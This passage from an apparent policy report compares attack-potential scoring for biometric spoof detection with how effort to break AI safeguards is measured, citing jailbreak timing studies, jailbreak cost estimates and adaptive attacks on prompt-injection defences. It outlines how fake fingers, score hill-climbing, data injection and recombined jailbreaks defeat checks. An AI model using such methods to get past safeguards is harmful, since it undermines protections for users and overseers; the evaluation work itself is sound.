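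Under these rules, Infineon would have had to examine all its certified chips with the faulty library and warn the card makers that used them, so Estonia might have learned of ROCA sooner. But the certificate holder makes the first assessment of a flaw in its own product, and it has the same interest in a generous score that developers have before certification. The rules also take effect only once someone knows of a vulnerability. Repeated evaluations of the same chips missed the EUCLEAK flaw, and a five-year limit would not have exposed it. Someone outside the scheme found it by investigating why the time taken by one calculation varied.

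## What happened when fingerprint and face recognition were rated this way?

Biometric systems recognise people by traits such as fingerprints, faces or voices. They are the closest precedent for a target recogniser because an attacker can fool them through the sensor without tampering with the software. Examples of these presentation attacks include pressing a silicone finger onto a fingerprint reader or holding a photograph up to a camera.

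The testing standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO/IEC, 2024) distinguishes impostors, who want the system to take them for someone else, from concealers, who don't want it to recognise them. Both need a fake that looks natural to the sensor and passes the system's quality checks, but an impostor's fake must match the victim's stored record, while a concealer's must not match anyone's. Building a decoy that looks like a tank is an impostor's task, and camouflaging a real tank is closer to a concealer's. The published fingerprint scores are for impostor attacks, so they are a better guide to decoys than to camouflage.

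### How many of these systems were learned?

From their descriptions, most of the systems with published scores do not appear to have been learned from data. The fingerprint matchers compare either minutiae (the points where ridges end or split) or the ridge pattern, which engineers chose because forensic examiners had long used them. Germany's BSI writes that a biometric system has to be "trained" to verify each user, but by this it means storing a template of the user's finger. For detecting fakes, BSI lists temperature limits, thresholds and typical movement patterns as settings. A developer can set a temperature limit by hand, though movement patterns may well come from data.

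Some detectors of fake biometrics use machine learning. ISO/IEC 30107-3 also covers algorithms that testers run on stored images, as in the LivDet competitions, where entrants usually train classifiers on pictures of real and fake fingers.

Face recognition is a better comparison for AI in weapons than fingerprint recognition, because current face recognition systems are neural networks that interpret camera images. Evaluators have long had a framework for it. *Protection Profile for Biometric Verification Mechanisms* (Tekampe and Leidner, 2008) lists face and iris recognition alongside fingerprints, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes attacks with printed photographs, phone screens, masks and make-up. But published attack-potential scores for face recognition are hard to find, so nearly all the evidence about scores comes from fingerprints.

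Evaluators who know that a sensor measures temperature can guess that a warm fake might pass. With a trained classifier, they don't know in advance which properties to imitate, so they have to discover by trial what it responds to.

### Two German profiles

In November 2009 BSI completed two protection profiles for fingerprint spoof detection, the part of a reader that tells real fingers from fake ones. BSI's *Fingerprint Spoof Detection Protection Profile based on Organisational Security Policies* (2009), numbered BSI-CC-PP-0062, lists no threats. Instead, it has a policy that the product must detect every fake in a standard toolbox of fake fingers. The product must output yes or no, because a confidence value would leave the decision to the system that receives it.

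The assurance package follows EAL2 but leaves out the vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.2. BSI says that such an evaluation is "deliberately ignoring the fact that an attacker could try to circumvent" the product, for instance with a new kind of fake. BSI also adds a procedure for correcting flaws, which EAL2 does not require, because it expects people to find flaws in spoof detectors after certification.

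A certificate under this profile therefore covers a list of known fakes and specifies no limit on the attacker's effort, so it is not a bounded-adversary claim. It doesn't cover a fake that isn't on the list, even one that takes little skill or time to make.

The companion profile does describe threats. It requires the same four functions of spoof detection, logging, protection of leftover data and management of the settings. According to slides by TÜV Informationstechnik (2010), the testing company whose staff wrote PP-0062, it also adds a special component, AVA_VAN.E, which requires a vulnerability assessment but demands less resistance, presumably compared with the standard's own components. BSI generally recommends the companion as the preferred option.

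BSI says it has both profiles because some buyers only need to know whether spoof detection works as described. Example scores published two years later suggest another reason, since even a reader with effective spoof detection got only half the points it needed for the lowest ordinary level. If BSI had insisted on AVA_VAN.2, few products could have passed. The two profiles look like different ways around that problem, although BSI does not describe them that way.

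Developers kept using the profile without attackers. BSI's *MorphoSmart Optic 301 Version 1.0* (2013) records a certificate for a fingerprint reader made by the French company Morpho and tested by TÜV Informationstechnik. The certificate's assurance components include no vulnerability analysis. Biometric Update's *Morpho receives Common Criteria Certification for spoof detection* quotes Morpho's chairman, who called the certification the first of its kind in the world and spoke of the need for rigorous evaluation. The article mentions a patented analysis of the skin but does not make clear whether the detector was learned. The announcement does not mention that the profile required no search for new fakes.

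*Security Target DERMALOG Fingerprint PAD Kit ZF1/F1* (Tiedemann and Tekampe, 2018) claims strict conformance to the same profile for a German product, and excludes fingerprint recognition itself from the evaluation. DERMALOG (2020) made the same claim for another reader more than ten years after BSI had recommended the alternative. BSI (2022) has since certified a broader profile for biometric mechanisms. The copy hosted by Common Criteria again lists threats, and covers identity verification as well as the detection of fakes.

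### Scoring a fake finger

Spain's National Cryptologic Centre and the Autonomous University of Madrid worked out how to score attacks on fingerprint systems in *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011), an optional Common Criteria guidance document. Evaluators use the CEM's points but, as with smartcards, score identifying an attack and exploiting it separately. They then add the two scores, so the thresholds are higher.

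| Sum of both phases | Potential the attack requires | The product resists |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | Basic | No rating |
| 20–27 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 28–34 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 35–42 | High | Moderate |
| 43 or more | Beyond High | High |

The Spanish team treats fingerprints as public information, since people leave them on everything they touch. Scoring begins only once the attacker has the victim's print or a mould of the finger. The team also assumes the worst case, that some material and method yields a "golden fake", which fools a particular sensor almost every time. It counts the search for this fake as the identification phase of the attack.

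In the simplest example with a mould, the victim presses a finger into wax or modelling clay. The attacker casts copies in silicone, gelatine or similar materials and tries them on the reader until one works. The table scores this attack against three readers, listing the identification score first and the exploitation score second.

| Factor | No detection of fakes | Effective detection | Highly effective detection |
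|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 + 0 | 2 + 0 | 4 + 0 |
| Expertise | 0 + 0 | 3 + 0 | 3 + 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 + 0 | 2 + 0 | 5 + 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 + 0 | 3 + 0 | 6 + 1 |
| Equipment | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| The product resists | No rating | No rating | Basic |

The times are estimates. The team assigns a week to the unprotected reader "from our experience", and offers the examples as illustrations.

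Half of each protected reader's points come from the difficulty of getting a reader to practise on and information about it. In the middle column, these two factors account for 5 of the 10 points, because the vendor sells the reader only to institutions. In the right-hand column, 11 of the 22 points come from the same two factors during identification. If a reader of either kind were sold on an auction site and someone published how its detector works, its score would fall to 5 or 11, although it would detect fakes as well as before.

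A good detection rate doesn't guarantee a good score either. In another example, the attacker starts from an image of a fingerprint, has a company etch it onto a circuit board and casts the fake from that. The reader's detector rejects more than 80% of fakes, but a proficient person can still find one that works in less than two weeks, and a layman can then repeat the attack within a day. The attack scores 5 points and the reader gets no rating.

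Scores also depend on what other people have published. In one example in the guidance, an attacker has stolen a minutiae template, a file of coordinates, and has to reconstruct a realistic fingerprint from it. Writing the software takes an expert more than six months, which adds 19 points for time and 6 for expertise. The total of 25 means the fingerprint reader resists Basic attackers. But in another example that needs the same software, the team assumes the attacker gets it from someone else. Under that assumption, the attacker in the first example would only have to find a suitable material, and the total could drop to about 1. The team warns that most of the points in its examples no longer apply once someone has published the attack.

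### Climbing towards a match

A matcher scores how similar a submitted template is to the stored one, and the system accepts the user if the score exceeds a threshold. In a hill-climbing attack, the attacker connects to the input and output of the matcher, submits a random template, and reads the score. The attacker then makes small changes to the template, keeping those that raise the score, until the system accepts it. Attackers repeatedly query other AI systems in a similar way.

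If a matcher falsely accepts a random fingerprint once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who submits random templates needs about 1,000 attempts on average. The Spanish team assumes that hill-climbing needs half as many. As a countermeasure, the matcher in its example gives only coarse scores, for instance in steps of 1 instead of 0.1, which hides small improvements from the attacker. The team assumes that this makes the attack 100 times slower, so it takes 50,000 attempts, or about nine days at 15 seconds each.

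| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 2 |
| Expertise | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 5 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 16 | 14 |

The attack's total of 30 points means it requires Moderate potential, so the product resists Enhanced-Basic attackers but fails AVA_VAN.4. The highest score in any of the guidance's examples is 34, one point short of what AVA_VAN.4 requires. That score is for a hill-climbing attack on a different system, which counters it by blocking the account for an hour after three failures.

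Hill-climbing scores so much higher than the fake fingers mainly because the attacker has to open the device and find the right connections. Equipment and access together contribute 17 of the 30 points. If the matcher sent its scores to a program on the attacker's own computer, those 17 points could disappear and leave 13, which earns no rating. The countermeasure adds only 2 points, although without it the attack would take about two hours instead of nine days.

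BSI's profile PP-0062 allows a detector of fakes to pass a likelihood score to the system behind it, but the user must not see that score, because an attacker could use it to improve a fake.

### Measuring error rates, then looking for new fakes

Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), ISO/IEC 19989-3, covers how to evaluate the detection of presentation attacks under the Common Criteria. It is based on BSI's guidance for its two profiles and combines a functional test with an attack search in one evaluation.

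In the functional test, evaluators present a defined set of fakes and measure how often the product accepts them. The standard sets minimum test sizes and maximum error rates. A product must pass before the vulnerability assessment begins, because there is little point in looking for clever fakes if the product accepts ordinary ones. In the penetration tests that follow, evaluators vary the fakes and try to build one that works, using no more effort than the claimed attack potential allows.

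ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes a product that does well in the functional test but fails the evaluation because the evaluator has made a golden fake, and one attack that works repeatedly is enough to fail a product. PP-0062 stops after the functional test, so a reader certified under it may have an excellent detection rate and still be easy to fool.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 suggests a way to search for the golden fake. Evaluators first try many fakes, then test each one that got through more extensively. Under the strictest rule, any fake that gets through at least twice counts as successful. If a fake falls short of the chosen threshold, evaluators should try to improve how they make or present it before giving up. Skill in making and presenting fakes therefore matters a great deal. Fakes are often handmade, and two batches from the same recipe can perform differently.

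An annex to ISO/IEC 19989-3 contains worked calculations of attack potential. According to the contents list published by DIN, the German standards body, the examples cover a simple system without detection of fakes, fingerprints with detection, and fingerprints with advanced detection. The earlier Spanish guidance used the same progression.

The points have changed since 2011. A European research project called BEAT proposed a scale for biometrics that adds two factors to the general ones, the difficulty of obtaining the victim's biometric trait and the attack's success rate. The Spanish team's earlier scoring had left out the work of getting the print, and the CEM's table has no factor for the chance that an attack fails.

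The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for secure login, applies the BEAT scale to mobile devices. It assumes that the attacker knows the product and has access to it, which is realistic for a phone that anyone can buy. It then considers time, expertise, equipment and the source of the biometric trait at three levels. The assumption removes the points for secrecy that made up half the scores of the protected readers in 2011, so all the resistance to attack must come from the detector.

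A single factor can also decide which fakes evaluators have to try. BIO-iTC (2023), the technical community for biometrics in the Common Criteria, reviewed some test attacks in which the victim presses a finger into the moulding material. Because the victim has to cooperate, it raised the points for the window of opportunity from 2 to 4. This brought the total to 10, which put the attacks beyond a Basic attacker and so outside the required tests. BIO-iTC says other organisations rate cooperation even higher. In 2011 the Spanish team had given no points for the victim's cooperation, on the grounds that it does not reflect the strength of the reader. Both choices are defensible, but they lead to very different claims about the same attack.

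### The acceptance rate at a given attack potential

ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines a measure that connects a measured error rate to a bounded attacker. For one type of fake, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of presentations in which the whole system accepts the fake as the victim:

IAPAR(s) = accepted presentations of type s / all presentations of type s

A type means one recipe, such as gelatine fingers from a particular mixture. The rate at a given attack potential, IAPAR_AP, is that of the most successful type an attacker with potential AP can use:

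IAPAR_AP = max IAPAR(s), over the tested types s that need no more than AP

The standard uses the phrase "at or below" the given attack potential only for a similar measure, which covers the fake detector alone. The same reading makes sense here, because a strong attacker can also use a simple fake. Attack potential should be calculated according to the ISO/IEC 19989 series.

Suppose a laboratory presents four types of fake to a reader, 100 times each. The numbers are invented.

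| Type of fake | Potential it requires | Accepted | IAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper print | Basic | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| Gelatine | Basic | 4 of 100 | 4% |
| Silicone | Basic | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Layered fake made with confidential design data | Moderate | 45 of 100 | 45% |

The IAPAR is 12% at Basic and 45% at Moderate. A buyer learns more from these two figures than from a pass or fail result or an average. The three Basic fakes average 5.3%, but a sensible attacker would use silicone, which works best, rather than choose a fake at random. ISO/IEC therefore recommends the maximum, and adds that less informed attackers, who pick whichever fake is easiest to make, would succeed less often.

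The 12% figure applies to a single presentation. If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of getting in would be 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%, with three attempts and 72% with ten. The sample is also small, so 12 acceptances in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 20%. The paper print, which never worked, could still have a true rate of up to 3%.

Attempts may not be independent. Suppose the laboratory made ten silicone fingers and presented each one ten times. One finger got through all ten times, two others got through once each, and the other seven never did. The IAPAR is again 12%, yet one finger opens the reader every time. An evaluator who noticed this would fail the product, but a buyer who saw only the rate would think the attack usually fails. The Spanish guidance supports the evaluator's verdict. It defines a success rate as the share of attacked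 accounts that an attack breaks, and gives an example in which gummy fingers break nine accounts out of ten after 2.44 attempts on average. It adds that an evaluator may not need these figures, because one fake that breaks a few accounts almost at once is enough to fail the product.

ISO/IEC also warns that a fake detector's reported performance gives no information about its effectiveness against untested attacks. If someone later finds that a glycerine mixture, also within Basic potential, works 60% of the time, the rate at Basic should have been 60% all along. Apart from sampling error, the highest measured rate can only be too low. Similarly, the CEM's lowest score can only overstate a product's resistance.

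The rate also depends on the scoring. Suppose the silicone fake scores 8 points, including 2 for the window of opportunity, and requires the victim's cooperation. A decision like BIO-iTC's would raise its score to 10 and move it to Enhanced-Basic. The IAPAR at Basic would then fall from 12% to 4%. Two laboratories that score the same fake differently could therefore publish different rates from the same test results.

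Finally, a developer can lower the IAPAR by making the matcher stricter. ISO/IEC illustrates this with a system that accepts no fakes but rejects 65% of genuine users. With a looser threshold, it accepts 41% of fakes and rejects 1% of genuine users. Evaluators must therefore also report the sum of the two rates, which is 65% for the strict setting and 42% for the loose one. In a better case, an optimised threshold accepts 3% of fakes and rejects 4% of genuine users, for a sum of 7%. The sum makes it harder to hide a useless system behind a low IAPAR. However, it gives accepted fakes and rejected users equal weight, while a bank and a gym would probably weigh them differently.

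The IAPAR at a given attack potential is best read as the result of a finite test. It gives the success rate of the best fake the laboratory made within a certain limit on resources. It adds to a bounded-adversary claim by showing how close the tested attacks came to working, but it can't replace the search for better ones.

### Attacks that bypass the sensor

A sensor-based test doesn't cover an attacker who feeds data directly into the system. The Spanish guidance scored such an attack in 2011. In its example, a proficient person spends up to a month finding the connection through which fingerprint images reach the software, then sends in images from a large collection until one matches. At one false acceptance in 1,000 and three seconds per attempt, finding a match takes about an hour. Identification scores 14 and exploitation 10, for a total of 24, which means the product resists Basic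 attackers.

Remote identity checks have made such attacks more relevant. A customer who opens a bank account may have to film their face with their own phone or through a web browser. An attacker can then replace the data that the camera sends instead of holding a mask in front of it. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* proposes a separate standard for testing defences against this. The proposal includes tests of whether the system still accepts legitimate users, but it leaves out presentation attacks, which ISO/IEC 30107 covers. It also excludes attacks at other points in the system, evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms, and injected data that the system rejects only for poor quality.

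An illustrative rescoring of the 2011 attack for a phone shows why older ratings don't carry over. The attacker owns the phone, so access scores 0, and a free program replaces the camera's data, so equipment scores 0. A proficient person still needs up to a month to make the method work, which scores 4 + 3 = 7 points. After that, a layman can repeat it within a day, which scores 0. The total falls from 24 to 7, and the system gets no rating. The recogniser could be the same in both cases, since the 17 missing points measured only how hard it was to reach its input.

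## How are attackers on AI systems bounded today?

Researchers who test AI systems rarely score attacks in points. They usually set limits in advance on how much the attacker may change the input, what the attacker knows and can access, or how much effort the attacker spends. Limits on effort come closest to attack potential. An attacker can stay within one of these limits while far exceeding another, so it matters which one a claim uses.

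### Limits on the size of the change

Research on image classifiers has mostly limited the size of the change. Let *x* be an image, *f* the network and δ the change that the attacker makes to the pixel values. A typical claim is

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. With ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, for example, a classifier would still recognise a photograph of a stop sign however an attacker altered it, as long as no pixel value moved by more than 8 steps. People would hardly notice such a change.

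A mathematical proof can establish the claim for some networks and small values of ε. The proof holds against every attacker, including one with unlimited money and full knowledge of the network, which is more than a Common Criteria laboratory can conclude from a search. But it covers only the images for which someone has carried it out, and only changes within ε.

Real attackers have little reason to stay within ε. Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, note in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* that limits of this kind can be of little use for practical security. Someone who attacks a road sign controls only part of the picture, but can change that part as much as they like. The change can also be visible, because passers-by will ignore something that looks like graffiti. Suppose a sticker covers 1% of a photograph of 100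 by 100 pixels. It leaves 9,900 pixels unchanged and can move the other 100 by up to 255 steps, about 32 times the limit. A claim that holds within ε, however much money the attacker has, therefore doesn't cover a sticker that costs a few cents.

### Limits on knowledge and access

A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and parameters and can calculate how the output responds to any change in the input. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates black-box attackers who see the network's scores for every possible answer from those who see only the final answer. If a system withstands white-box attackers, its security doesn't depend on how much the attacker knows about it, much as if every attack scored 0 points for knowledge in the CEM.

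Testers can also limit the number of queries, the inputs an attacker submits. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi, 2023) calculates such a limit with an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps. For each route to the goal, the method adds the queries used by the preparatory steps to the fewest that any known technique needs. The smallest total over all routes is the minimum for the system. For one road-sign classifier it was 215 queries, so the operator might block any account that submits more.

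This figure supports the claim that none of the listed attacks works with fewer than 215 queries. An unlisted technique may need fewer, and an attacker with several accounts gets a separate allowance for each. The limit also does not cover work that the attacker does elsewhere. Adversarial inputs developed against a substitute network trained on similar public data often fool the real one as well, so an attacker can spend months and a great deal of computing power while submitting very few queries.

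A black-box claim fails if the attacker obtains the network's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Some developers publish them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes such open-weight models as particularly hard to protect, because users can easily remove the model's trained refusals and switch off separate monitoring programs. The institute also studied open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found the filtering effective, but not necessarily durable once someone trains the model further. The filtering may therefore protect against people who only use the model, but not against those who can retrain it.

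If the developer keeps the weights secret, a black-box claim depends on how hard the weights are to steal. The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research institute RAND, sorts attackers into five categories by the size of the operation they can mount.

| RAND's category | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | One | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professionals | One | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
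| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Top-priority operations by the leading agencies | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND pairs each category of attacker with a security level for resisting it. Its scale includes the number of people and the total budget, neither of which has a row in the CEM's table. It also distinguishes between attackers whose efforts last well beyond six months, where the CEM's points for time stop rising. But the categories describe attackers and provide no method for scoring a particular attack. To use them as a test, an evaluator would still have to judge which attacks ten professionals with a million dollars could carry out.

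### Limits on effort

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to defeat the safeguards of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its conversations with separate programs. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a range of harmful requests.

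In the institute's best-known comparison, the experts tested two leading systems' safeguards against biological misuse. The systems were released six months apart. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took over seven hours, about 40 times as much expert effort, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

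Both times measure effort that was enough to break the system, so each is an upper limit on that system's resistance, like the lowest score in a CEM evaluation. The comparison also covers only two systems and one team, which has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, team member Davies (2025) calls the time to attack "a pretty rough metric". For one model, the team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across providers, times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

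A model's general ability is a poor guide to its resistance. In a public attack competition, scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the improvement mainly to the effort that companies put into their safeguards. A claim about resistance must therefore specify the model, the version of its safeguards and the type of request, just as a certificate must specify the target of evaluation. In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

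The progress between the two systems in the institute's comparison would make little difference to their CEM ratings. Ten minutes and seven hours both fall within "up to one day", which earns no points. If an expert carried out both attacks with free access and an ordinary computer, each would score 6 and neither system would meet any component. For the first system, 6 may be too high, because its attack was already public. A fortyfold improvement would not earn a certificate, though it can matter a great deal to a company that wants to discourage casual misuse.

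FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures attackers' effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models against requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among others. The researchers built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak elements and submitted several hundred thousand prompts. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. They then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal attack.

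| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, over $14,000 if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, over $14,000 if one exists |

FAR.AI adds that the last two figures do not prove safety. The researchers held some attacks back, and the headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise in jailbreaking increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

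A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why expertise can undermine such a figure. Suppose a tester tries 7,000 randomly chosen combinations at $2 each, for $14,000, and none works. The tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 2,300 combinations work, so an attacker who also chose at random would spend at least about $4,700 on average. But a skilled attacker learns from near misses and doesn't choose at random, so the result gives no lower limit on that person's costs. Similarly, testing a system on thousands of random photographs of stop signs reveals little about how it would handle a sign that an opponent has altered with a sticky note.

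The table sets the three kinds of limit side by side.

| Limit | Example of a claim | Evidence for it | How an attacker can keep to this limit and exceed another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | No change of up to 8 steps per pixel alters the answer | Proof for particular images, or a search that found nothing | Know every weight and spend months on the attack |
| Access | No listed attack works with fewer than 215 queries | Comparison of known techniques | Prepare at length on a substitute and use a large sticker |
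| Effort | No universal jailbreak found for under $14,000 | A search that found nothing | Have the weights, or change the input without restriction |

A developer can combine the limits. A claim of robustness against white-box attackers who may alter 5% of an image and spend a month on the attack is more informative than a claim with only one of these conditions, although testers still have to search for such attacks.

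### From hours of effort to a safety case

An estimate of the hours an attack takes is of little use until someone decides whether that is enough. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators compare the attack-potential score with a threshold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use) for AI assistants. In it, a hypothetical developer has testers attack the safeguards and estimates the effort needed to evade them. The developer then enters that estimate into a model of how far the extra effort would deter people from misuse, and uses the result to argue that the remaining risk is low.

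Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year want to use an assistant for harm. If 400 of them would persist for 10 minutes but only 50 for seven hours, safeguards that take seven hours to defeat instead of 10 minutes would deter another 350 people. This estimate depends on motivation, which the CEM leaves out of its sum. It also requires knowing how many people have harmful intentions and how persistent they are, which is much harder to measure than the time a tester needs.

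The estimate would no longer hold if someone published the seven-hour jailbreak, because everyone else could then repeat it in minutes and the number of undeterred people would return to 400. The smartcard scale deals with this by scoring identification and exploitation separately. Clymer and colleagues instead want a continuous signal of risk while the assistant is in use, so that the developer can respond quickly to new threats. That suits a service the developer can change at any time better than a certificate with a fixed date would. But their hypothetical developer runs the attack tests itself. Developers have the same interest in a generous estimate under the CEM, but there a separate laboratory does the testing.

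### Scores for attacks on learned components

Other researchers have tried to score the feasibility of attacks on learned components more directly. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, start with a questionnaire about the system and one type of attacker, such as an employee or a customer. They convert the owner's answers to values between 0 and 1 and multiply the values for every factor that an attack depends on:

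F = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

If an attacker can easily place objects in front of the camera (0.8), has fairly similar training data (0.5) and gets some feedback on the results (0.5), the attack's feasibility is the product of the three, 0.2. A zero for any factor rules the attack out, as "None" does for the CEM's window of opportunity. The software takes the logarithm of the feasibility and rescales it so that the easiest attack gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. It multiplies the result by the success rate of similar attacks in published research and by a value for the damage. The final score runs from 0 to 10.

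FRAME can rank attacks on one system, but it is unsuitable for a bounded-adversary claim because it rescales the scores. If the owner made every attack ten times less feasible, the easiest would still get 1. Its security questions cover access, feedback and knowledge, but not directly the attacker's time, expertise or equipment, although an owner may consider these when rating an action as "hard".

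Developers and researchers working on six organisations' systems agreed with FRAME's choice of the main threats, and three specialists rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. The specialists saw the software's ranking before they judged it, which probably raised their ratings. A better test would ask them to rank the attacks before seeing the software's ranking. The specialists also recommended adding a question about the number of queries, since monitoring may detect an attacker who submits many.

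Yamaguchi's attack trees give a probability of attack as well as a minimum number of queries. For each technique, the method multiplies the error rate the technique causes in an experiment by a value for how easily attackers can obtain and use it. It then picks the best technique for each route, multiplies by the probabilities of the other steps, and takes a weighted sum over the routes. For a classifier of shop items, the probability changed as follows.

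| Protection | Estimated probability of attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.105% |
| Training on adversarial inputs | 0.158% |
| Limit on queries | 0.0028% |
| Both | 0.0013% |

Training on adversarial inputs stopped white-box attacks and most attacks prepared on a substitute network, but the estimated probability rose by half because one query-based technique became more effective. A developer who tested only against white-box attackers would have reported an improvement. The exact probabilities are less reliable than this pattern because the experiments used 50 test images and Yamaguchi assigned many of the other values, such as probabilities of 1% to 10% for the conventional steps.

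Hamon and Junklewitz come closest to measuring what an attack requires in practice. They tried to reproduce a published white-box attack in which a printed patch makes a classifier misread road signs. They examined how easily someone can repeat the attack from the published description and code (reproducibility) and how well it works in conditions the attacker doesn't control (applicability).

Reproducing the attack took considerable programming, because the paper omitted important settings and the published code needed repairs. The reproduced version eventually achieved an average success rate of 75% in simulated conditions, close to the 78% from the original code. With a different set of simulated conditions, the rate fell to 55%. In another test, the patch succeeded in 70% of cases without added disturbances, 35% with a brighter image and 23% with a change of perspective. Combining the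 change of perspective with a small rotation of the patch, a shift in its colour and a brighter, more saturated image reduced the rate to 7%.

They also printed patches and put them on a real stop sign in a laboratory, where small changes in the camera's angle or distance could make the attack fail. Although they were experts in both AI and security, they could not find a reliable way to make working patches in the limited time they had. They concluded that such attacks on real roads would require significant resources and knowledge. This is useful evidence about one attack in 2023, but better software could reduce the effort. An attacker might also get a similar effect more easily by altering the sign at random.

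| CEM factor | FRAME | Attack trees | Hamon and Junklewitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | No question | Not counted | Discussed, not scored |
| Expertise | No question | Partly, through the availability of software | Discussed, not scored |
| Knowledge | Training data and model | White-box or black-box routes | White-box attack only |
| Window of opportunity | Access to inputs, feedback | Queries | Viewing conditions |
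| Equipment | No question | Not scored separately | Described, not scored |
| No matching factor | Published success rates, damage | Measured error rates | Success in changed conditions |

All three methods include a success rate, which the CEM's table lacks, but none has a scale for time. They measure an attack's success and the access it needs more carefully than the work it takes. A rating for learned components would have to combine success rate with effort, as the biometric measure IAPAR_AP does by reporting a success rate at a given attack potential.

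None of these methods belongs to a certification scheme. Hamon and Junklewitz noted in 2023 that ISO/IEC and ETSI, a European standards body, were developing standards for AI security controls. Such a standard can specify which protections an operator should install without rating how strong an attacker they withstand. The Common Criteria already offers one way to rate this outside biometrics, because a certification body can prescribe its own rating table for a type of product, as European bodies did for smartcards. A table for AI would need data on how long attacks on learned components take, and the AI Security Institute's measurements are an early example.

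### What happens when attackers adapt

A defence can appear highly resistant in tests only because the testers used the wrong attacks. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences for language models, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used ample computing power and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

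Two of the defences used the wording and layout of the prompt to try to keep the model focused on the user's request. Fixed attacks from an existing test set succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the same defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. The study also included a competition in which over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks against one of these same defences and 178 against the other.

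These results concern published defences tested one at a time, so they don't show that a company's combined safeguards would fail as badly. They don't measure effort either, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. But they are strong evidence against any rating based on a fixed set of attacks. They also weaken FRAME's treatment of defences, which multiplies an attack's risk score by its published success rate against the defended system. If that rate is 30%, a risk of 6.0 becomes 1.8. But if the published tests didn't adapt to the defence, the true rate could be 90%, in which case the score should be 5.4.

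Nasr and colleagues also set a stricter standard for security than the Common Criteria does. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if ordinary hardware can break it with a fixed amount of computing, such as 24 hours on a cluster of graphics processors. In the CEM, a defence that took the same effort to break would earn some credit. If an expert already has the attack program and needs a day on such a cluster, the attack scores 6 for expertise and either 0 or 4 for equipment, depending on whether the evaluator treats a rented cluster as standard or specialised. With a total of 10 points, the system would meet AVA_VAN.2. Both positions are reasonable, because a day's computing is a trivial obstacle to a government and a real one to a teenager, so a security claim can avoid the disagreement by naming the attacker.

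Attackers can also automate their work. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers had such a tool, the hours an expert once needed would no longer be a good measure of the effort, for the same reason that a free program lowers a CEM score. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve, and thinks defenders are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

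Defenders reply that safeguards can be worthwhile even if they can be broken. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available. During this "adaptation buffer", governments and companies can prepare other protections. FAR.AI is more optimistic about the weak models in its test, because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which other developers already use a defence. These replies are strongest for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can fix a new jailbreak for every user at once. The developer can't do that for open-weight models, because copies run on other people's machines.

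## How would an attack on a weapon's target recogniser be scored?

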